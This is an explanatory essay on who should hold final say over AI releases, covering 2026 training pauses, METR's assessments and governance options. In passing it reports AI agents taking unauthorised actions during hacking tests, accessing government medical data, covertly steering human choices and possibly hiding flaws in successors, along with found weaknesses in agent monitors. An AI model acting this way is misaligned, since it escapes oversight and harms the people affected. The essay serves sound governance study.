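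OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records that one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a new model. Outsiders can test GPT-6.2 Astra for deception, but they can't judge how much the delay achieved because they can't compare Astra with the model OpenAI withheld.

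The objectors are easier to identify in an earlier OpenAI decision. In March 2026, the company indefinitely postponed a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT. According to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026), staff objected because of risks to users' safety and mental health, the system for checking ages made too many errors, and advisers warned that the feature could become a "suicide coach". The objectors appear to have succeeded, but investors also had doubts, and OpenAI was moving away from risky consumer products at the time. Staff are in a much stronger position when they object to a feature that investors don't want either than when they object to the company's flagship model, so the case shows little about what would happen if they had to win on their own.

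### Anthropic's two pauses

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks, for reasons much like OpenAI's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that two incidents had come to light in late July, and that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of them. The incidents happened during tests that deliberately ran the models without their normal safeguards against hacking.

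Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before it could return to its old job. This requirement is sensible because it gives product managers who want their engineers back a reason to help them finish the security work. The check would be stronger if someone outside the product organisation decided whether a team had met the criteria, and Anthropic may well have arranged this.

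Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the second pause, unlike the first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay on his own website on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. News reports disagreed about what he had paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause on the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a delay in training, despite its headline. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) mentioned both.

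The two measures affect different stages of a model's life. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. A pause on general release affects models that Anthropic has already trained, and Anthropic can still use them internally or give them to selected customers.

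They also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. If Anthropic broke its pause on general release, customers would notice a new model within hours. If pretraining began in December, nobody outside the company would notice, since companies don't usually announce when they start a training run. Anthropic has a legal reason to be truthful, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, but investors would still need a leak or a lawsuit to find out that training had begun.

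*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay. The passage begins "We recently decided" and doesn't identify anyone who argued for or against the delay. Under Anthropic's policy, "we" should include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the final decision with Amodei, but the public can't tell whether the officer proposed the delay, accepted it or wanted a longer one.

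Objectors outside the company may have influenced Amodei, but they had no power to make him do anything. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters against recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

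Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would be giving up almost half its lead. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. But a leader can delay more easily than a company that is behind, and Karpf (2026) had argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was winning the race. Investors don't seem to have punished the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

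Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei proposes that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time for an international agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that companies can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may be sincere, but this leaves the decision with people whose company depends on their continuing to believe that AI can be built safely.

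### Who judges that a threshold has been met?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The worry is that models could improve faster than people can test them. Suppose the length of the tasks models can complete used to double every six months and now doubles every three. It would grow fourfold instead of twofold between two Risk Reports published six months apart. A safeguard that was adequate at the time of the first report could be badly out of date by the second.

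In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data. METR estimated that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

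Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It did so in its amended S-1, the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Under the policy, the threshold applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. Anthropic based its declaration on its expectations and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

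By acting on a forecast, Anthropic treated the threshold as met earlier than if it had waited for proof, as a cautious company should. But it also avoided conceding that METR was right about the present, and a forecast is harder for an outsider to check than a measurement. If Anthropic had expected slower progress, it could have declared that it hadn't met the threshold, and METR would have needed Anthropic's own data to dispute the forecast.

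METR could review the evidence and publish its disagreement, but it had no power to make Anthropic change its assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Reports, so they judge whether the company has met its thresholds. They also have a reason to delay concluding that it has, because a heavily redacted report on a model that dramatically accelerates research requires an outside review.

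METR may still have influenced the outcome, because the declaration followed so soon. The share sale may also explain it. Investors can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, so Anthropic's lawyers had a strong reason to avoid understating a risk that METR had just described in public. If the lawyers decided, this would be another case where safety staff prevailed because the law happened to support them.

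Readers can't check METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers speed up too, which is a reasonable concern, since it was about how to make AI research faster. But the public now has to choose between two organisations' judgements without seeing what they disagree about. Carmakers partly avoid this problem because ISO 26262 requires an independent review of the hazard ratings.

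### Departures as evidence

Resignations are one of the few ways outsiders hear from people who disagreed with a company's decisions. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon later spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters.

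Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, shared much of Coxon's worry. He publicly gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of extinction within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, so they probably disagreed less about how dangerous AI is than about whether Anthropic was making things better or worse. In October, Amodei defended the company's record by saying it had held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). If true, this shows that Anthropic sometimes gave up sales for safety, but it doesn't settle whether the company was also speeding up a dangerous race.

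David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is more relevant to release decisions. Robinson had led the writing of the company's safety reports, so he must have known a lot about its tests. He had quit by early October, calling OpenAI's culture "broken". The company replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier, so there was some evidence for its reply. Robinson could also have been right, because a company can stop a launch after a bad test result and still mistreat people who raise concerns they can't yet prove.

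Criticism this general is weak evidence that a manager overrode any particular objection. People also resign for several reasons, and employees who are satisfied with how their company handles safety don't usually say so publicly. The strongest evidence would be a former employee's account of a specific launch that included the test results, the objection and the name of the person who rejected it.

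OpenAI's board tested its formal authority more directly in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. The board had the right to dismiss the chief executive but couldn't uphold its decision without the staff's support. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. A law firm's review later found that the dismissal hadn't arisen from concerns about product safety, although Helen Toner, one of the three, said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In May 2024, the two leaders of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had created to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety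 had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had secured. Altman agreed that there was much more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups.

### Why stops are easier to see than overrides

A company that stops a launch for safety reasons can present itself as responsible, while one that overrides an objection has a strong incentive not to disclose it. Suppose safety staff at an AI developer seriously object to 20 launches, and its leaders stop five and go ahead with the other 15. If the company announces four of the stops, and a leak or a resignation reveals one of the overrides, safety staff will seem to have won four of five disputes (80%), when they actually won five of 20 (25%).

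The public record also omits objections that succeeded without publicity, such as when a tester finds a fault and the team fixes it within days. These cases could outnumber both the announced stops and the hidden overrides, so the record is a poor guide to how often safety staff win and could overstate or understate it.

Companies have also made it costly for people to correct the record. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from these agreements. Former employees can now speak more freely, but they still cannot disclose confidential information, which can include the test results that would support their account.

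Axios notes that AI companies, under very light federal regulation, largely decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour by their models. Jackson gives the example of OpenAI, which apparently didn't tell officials for weeks that its agents had accessed medical data held by the Australian government. If outsiders can wait weeks to hear about an intrusion like that, they are unlikely to hear at all when a vice-president rejects a safety memo in a meeting.

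The decisions to hold back models in 2026 show that leaders of the largest AI developers will sometimes accept a delay that loses them customers or part of their lead. They don't show that anyone could have forced those leaders to stop. Evidence of that would be a case in which a chief executive wanted to launch a model, a safety officer or committee refused, and the model stayed unreleased. When NASA sent Boeing's Starliner capsule home empty in 2024, the public knew that Boeing had wanted to put the astronauts on board and that NASA had refused. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described a disagreement like that over any of the models it held back in 2026.

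## Who should have the final say at an AI developer?

Nobody at an AI developer has quite the right incentives to decide alone. Managers tend to release too much, because other people suffer most of the harm, and safety staff tend to block too much if the company blames them only for accidents. The final say could rest with the product leader, with safety staff, with both jointly, with a committee of the board or a trust, or with a body outside the company. Much of the disagreement over these options is about whose bias is easiest to correct.

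### What each decision-maker stands to lose

Suppose a launch has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of harm, and a delay to fix the problem would cost the company $5 million. The expected harm is:

0.02 × $500 million = $10 million

Waiting costs half as much as launching, so the company should wait. But suppose it would bear only a fifth of the harm, through compensation, fines and lost customers. It then expects to lose $2 million by launching and $5 million by waiting, so it launches, even if everyone involved is careful and honest.

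If the chance of harm is only 0.1%, the expected harm falls to $0.5 million, a tenth of the cost of waiting, and the company should launch. But a safety officer with a veto will still block the launch if the company judges them only on accidents.

| Decision-maker | At a 2% chance of harm | At a 0.1% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all the harm | Waits ($10 million against $5 million) | Launches ($0.5 million against $5 million) |
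| A company that bears a fifth of the harm | Launches ($2 million against $5 million) | Launches ($0.1 million against $5 million) |
| A veto holder judged only on accidents | Blocks | Blocks |

In general, the company waits only if:

p × s × H > D

Here p is the chance of harm, H is the size of the harm, s is the company's share of it, and D is the cost of delay. Someone who counts all the harm would wait whenever the chance of harm is above 1%, but this company waits only when it is above 5%, so it will wrongly launch when the chance is between 1% and 5%.

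These sums assume that the delay removes the danger completely. If the fix only halves the chance of harm, waiting prevents $5 million of expected harm and breaks even. The sums also include the company's losses from a delay but not its users' losses, and they leave out competitors. If a rival releases a similar model next week, waiting may prevent very little harm.

Money is also a poor measure of deaths. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the share of the harm it pays for shrinks towards zero in a true catastrophe, however strict the law is.

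The biggest omission is that nobody knows whether the chance is 2% or 0.1%. The right decision depends on which is correct, and the people best placed to estimate the chance usually have a stake in the answer. Whoever produces the estimate may therefore have more real authority than whoever approves the release.

### The product leader decides

An applied scientist in *Minimum Viable Ethics* thought product managers should have the final say. That is reasonable, since product managers have to consider the people a product helps as well as those it hurts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the same arrangement at a higher level, with the chief executive deciding after hearing from an advisory group.

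Jonas Schuett, who researches AI governance, recommends a more structured version in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). Product teams are responsible for the risks, risk and compliance staff challenge those teams, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. The EU's code of practice divides the work in much the same way. Managers still make the decision, but they no longer choose who checks their work.

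Checking doesn't change what managers stand to lose, though. A product leader can listen to excellent advice about the 2% risk and still launch, because the company would bear only a fifth of the harm. One answer is to raise the company's share. In the example, a company that had to pay for more than half of the harm would wait. Stricter liability could achieve this for the company. Bonuses could do something similar for the product leader if safety counted for much more than it did at Boeing, where it made up about 4% of executives' bonuses.

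Leaving the decision to the product leader works best for harms that the company can afford to pay for and that courts can trace back to it. A missed blood clot probably meets both conditions, but an engineered epidemic doesn't. The case for this arrangement therefore weakens as the worst possible outcome becomes more severe.

### Safety staff hold a veto

At Rakova's workshop, several groups of practitioners wanted work to stop whenever someone with a veto objected. The Challenger disaster is probably the best argument for their position. If Thiokol's engineers had held a veto that their managers couldn't take away, they could have stopped the launch without having to persuade anyone.

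A safety officer with a veto will also block a launch that carries only a 0.1% risk. The company could try to correct this by deducting the cost of each delay from the officer's bonus, but an officer who loses money with every lost sale will soon think like a product manager. A better check is for someone outside the safety and product teams to review a sample of the officer's decisions, including approvals, and judge whether each was sensible given what the officer knew at the time. The company could also restrict the veto to severe harms. A veto of any scope gives the officer little power if the chief executive can dismiss them.

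It matters a great deal who gets the veto. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. If each of them had a veto, both companies would probably have to stop now. Whether that counts for or against giving them a veto depends on whether they are right.

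### Both must agree

Anthropic's policy gives the final decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. NASA requires its technical authorities to agree before a project manager accepts a risk to people. Because both arrangements require approval, a launch has to wait until the safety work is finished, whereas with a veto it can go ahead before then if nobody uses the veto.

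Requiring the safety officer to sign off on a launch also makes the officer answerable for it, whereas an officer with only a veto can let a doubtful launch go ahead without endorsing it.

But two people who share a decision can each blame the other for it. They can also deadlock, in which case the more powerful one usually wins. NASA handles deadlocks by sending the dispute up two separate chains of command, which a company could copy by sending it to a board committee. To limit the blaming, the company could make each person write down their own reasons for approving the launch, so that neither can later claim to have relied on the other.

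Over-blocking is harder to deal with. An officer judged only on accidents will withhold a signature as readily as use a veto. Anthropic reduced this problem, perhaps without intending to, when it gave the job to a co-founder in 2024. A co-founder gains from successful launches and so has a reason to approve safe ones. But that stake also makes the officer's incentives more like the chief executive's, which defeats much of the purpose of having a second person.

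### A board committee or trust decides

Outside directors don't get promoted for shipping a product, but at an ordinary company they still have to look after the shareholders, so they may count only the fifth of the harm that the company bears. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general go further by requiring its directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety. In the example, OpenAI's directors should count the full $10 million and wait.

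Other companies have moved in this direction, at least on paper. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House in September 2026. Under the accord, an independent committee of each company's board oversees safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

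A board's main weakness is that its outside directors rarely know much about a particular model. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett proposes giving the board its own source of information. Internal auditors would be independent of senior management, tell the directors where the company's risk management isn't working, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

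Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. An audit also examines a process over months, while a disputed launch may be two weeks away.

Even a well-informed board may be unable to enforce its decision. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days. Stopping one launch would provoke less resistance than dismissing a popular chief executive, but the directors would still need the staff to cooperate.

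### An outside body can block

Amodei has proposed an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. The law would let the government block training runs and releases, and would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

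Anthropic's CEO had argued for part of this in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

The best reason for a law is that it binds competitors. A company that waits alone pays the $5 million and may prevent little harm if its rival launches anyway. If both have to wait, neither loses customers to the other. Amodei writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

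In September, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, questioned why AI companies should need the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, an article on the conservative site Townhall (Bolt, 2026). He had a point, and Anthropic later delayed its next model without needing a law. But a company that slows down can't make its rivals do the same.

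Sacks raised a second objection after Amodei published his plan in November. He said the plan amounts to "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading firms shape the rules for their own benefit. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, but the many businesses building small custom models can't. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that brings in $100 billion and 40% for one that brings in $50 million.

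A law could avoid most of this by covering only the largest developers, as California's does. Amodei presumably has something similar in mind, since he calls his proposal frontier AI legislation. The drawback of exempting smaller developers is that safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note, also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Sacks is right to be suspicious of rules that the market leader helps to write, but that is a reason to examine the rules closely, not to deny the government any power to block a release.

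Others think Amodei's plan is much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, attacks Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. He supposes that models start building their successors and go through six generations. Six waits would then total 84 days, while the legal minimum that Amodei suggests would total a year or a year and a half. Lifland wants an international agreement because he believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China.

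An outside body can also have the veto holder's bias. If Congress blames officials for disasters but not for useful products that never appear, they have a strong reason to block the launch with the 0.1% risk. An understaffed body, however, may not block anything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, must evaluate a model before release but can't stop the release. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. This rule rewards companies for submitting complicated models to an overworked agency. If launches had to wait for the agency to finish its evaluation, companies would have a reason to support a bigger budget for it.

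Congress has also considered narrower powers for emergencies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proposed FRONTIER Act would give such powers to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Officials with emergency powers don't have to review every launch, so they would block fewer harmless launches, but they might act only after harm has begun.

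### Outsiders who can look but not block

Companies have been quicker to accept outsiders who inspect their work than outsiders who can stop it. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with roughly an employee's access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that nuclear power, banking and drug manufacturing already have similar inspections.

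METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer's internal systems in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved or see the relevant infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

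The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more assessments. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that merely make it look bad. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body like Anthropic's trust, and eventually to the government.

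Companies worry that assessors will learn trade secrets, take up employees' time and uncover misconduct that leads to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising the assessors, and making them wait before they work for a competitor. All of this seems manageable, since banks tolerate much the same.

The larger problem is that a company may still launch after an assessor finds a dangerous fault, even though the assessor can inform the board and so help it use its formal authority. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between METR and banking regulators, because banks obey their regulators under threat of serious government penalties. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testing also needs measurement standards,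 a duty to fix what the testers find, and a "clear allocation of responsibilities".

Voluntary access can also shrink. Pistillo and colleagues note that METR's later assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating was meant to verify how much computing power the company devoted to safety, but that this check was dropped from the plan midway. A legal right of access would make such cuts harder. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would require developers to have embedded evaluators.

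Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an industry standards body. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. The new body would test advanced models before release. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

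Voluntary membership undermines the comparison with FINRA. FINRA is private, but American law requires most brokers to join it, a government agency supervises it, and it can expel members from the business. An AI developer that disliked a test result could presumably leave a voluntary body. Common tests would still be useful, because a board could see that its company's model had failed a test that competitors' models had passed. But as Vellante (2026) observes of the White House accord in *The AI control gap*, somebody still has to establish what happens after an assessment identifies a problem.

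### An experiment with teams of AI agents

Nobody has tested these arrangements by randomly assigning them to companies, but *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with AI agents from November 2026. The researchers gave a task either to one agent or to a team of nine, and varied which team member was responsible for safety. All the agents were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and each team had a project manager and eight coders running on the same model.

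In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 people, so even a perfect one would miss half the cases. Catching 27 cases, the minimum for the 95% goal, would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

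The teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Making every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole program didn't reliably work, and neither did telling coders to report their concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do. This second arrangement was the closest the experiment came to having a product leader decide after hearing advice. Having agents review each other's work also failed, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

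Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked well for three of the five models. The most reliable method combined this with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work.

On average, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, probably because of diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would miss patients and try to fix it. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

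The other tasks gave weaker support. When the agents built a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones, the combined method again worked best, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects. An ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command helped the oldest model a lot, but the gap was already small for most of the newer ones.

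The experiment supports few conclusions about people, because the agents had no salaries, promotions or fear of dismissal, and none of them was trying to defeat the others. The manager appointed the safety lead because the researchers told it to, and had no launch date to protect. The experiment can't show whether a person with the same authority would use it against a boss, and the failure to do so is what went wrong at Thiokol. A safety lead that treated every patient would also have got a perfect safety score, at four times the budget. The experiment is better evidence about how to organise AI agents, which do a growing share of the work at AI developers.

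### When AI systems do much of the work

People at AI companies still decide whether to train or release a model, according to Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other hidden faults. But AI agents increasingly prepare those decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led a task if it did most of the work from a general request, while people supervised and approved the result.

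This could leave executives with formal authority but little actual control. In the earlier example, a vice-president who could judge 20% of launches left 72% to the product team. Suppose AI agents run the tests and write the reports, and can judge 95% of launches, while the vice-president can judge only 5%. The agents' recommendations would then decide 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of launches.

People already review only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag each week, or one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly trying to promote. How worrying that is depends on how often they would have chosen it without the agent's influence.

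A flawed AI agent is a particularly bad judge of its own successor because it could overlook the same flaw in the next model, or deliberately hide it, and recommend release. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of decisions that only people may make, such as approving large training runs, releasing models and weakening the oversight of AI agents. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but hasn't specified which.

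A list alone would invite rubber-stamping, so they also propose a test in which the company occasionally slips a deliberately flawed proposal in among the real ones and counts how often executives reject it. American airport security does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. If executives approve 18 flawed proposals out of 20, their signature means very little. The test would probably overstate how carefully executives review proposals, since people pay more attention when they suspect a test.

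The main argument against keeping people in charge is speed. Anthropic reports that around 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for human input, and a company that removes the wait may overtake one that doesn't. This argument applies more strongly to routine work than to releases. A company releases a major model only a few times a year, so letting a person take several days over each one slows the company down relatively little.

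Stopping an AI agent is more urgent than releasing a model. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but shutting the agent down took another two and a half hours. It would make sense to let quite junior staff stop an agent, even if only senior people can release a model, because an agent stopped by mistake is easy to restart.

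### What the decision-maker has to understand

None of these arrangements works if the person with the final say doesn't understand the decision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a well-written safety report used to be good evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. It is weaker evidence now that companies are in a hurry and AI can produce a coherent report that no person has thought through.

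One proposal is that a decision-maker should understand four things: the decision itself, why it has been framed that way, the system in the setting where people will use it, and the argument that the system is safe. They should be able to explain each one, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it, and revise their view of it when the evidence changes. The decision-maker would record this understanding in a personal statement, along with anything they don't understand and whether it matters.

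The framing might be the most important of the four for the vice-president deciding on the chatbot. If the product manager presents a choice between launching on time and waiting six weeks, the vice-president should ask why launching without medical topics isn't an option. The vice-president might also have to show an understanding of the system by predicting how many dangerous answers the chatbot will give each day if 10,000 people a day ask about leg pain. At the tester's rate of three in fifty, it would give 600. Someone who approved the launch because "three bad answers" sounded like a small number might reconsider.

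Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, and on a well-known argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found that looking for gaps in understanding also led them to improve the system and the safety argument. They have designed tests for decision-makers but haven't given them to anyone yet, so it isn't known whether people who score well make better decisions, or whether a confident executive could pass after a few hours of coaching.

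No chief executive can master every detail of a frontier model either, and the method lets them rely on other people's expertise where there is good reason to trust it. The simplest requirement, that whoever approves a launch must be able to state the case against it, may be the most useful. The officials who approved Challenger's launch couldn't have met it, because they didn't know about the engineers' objection.
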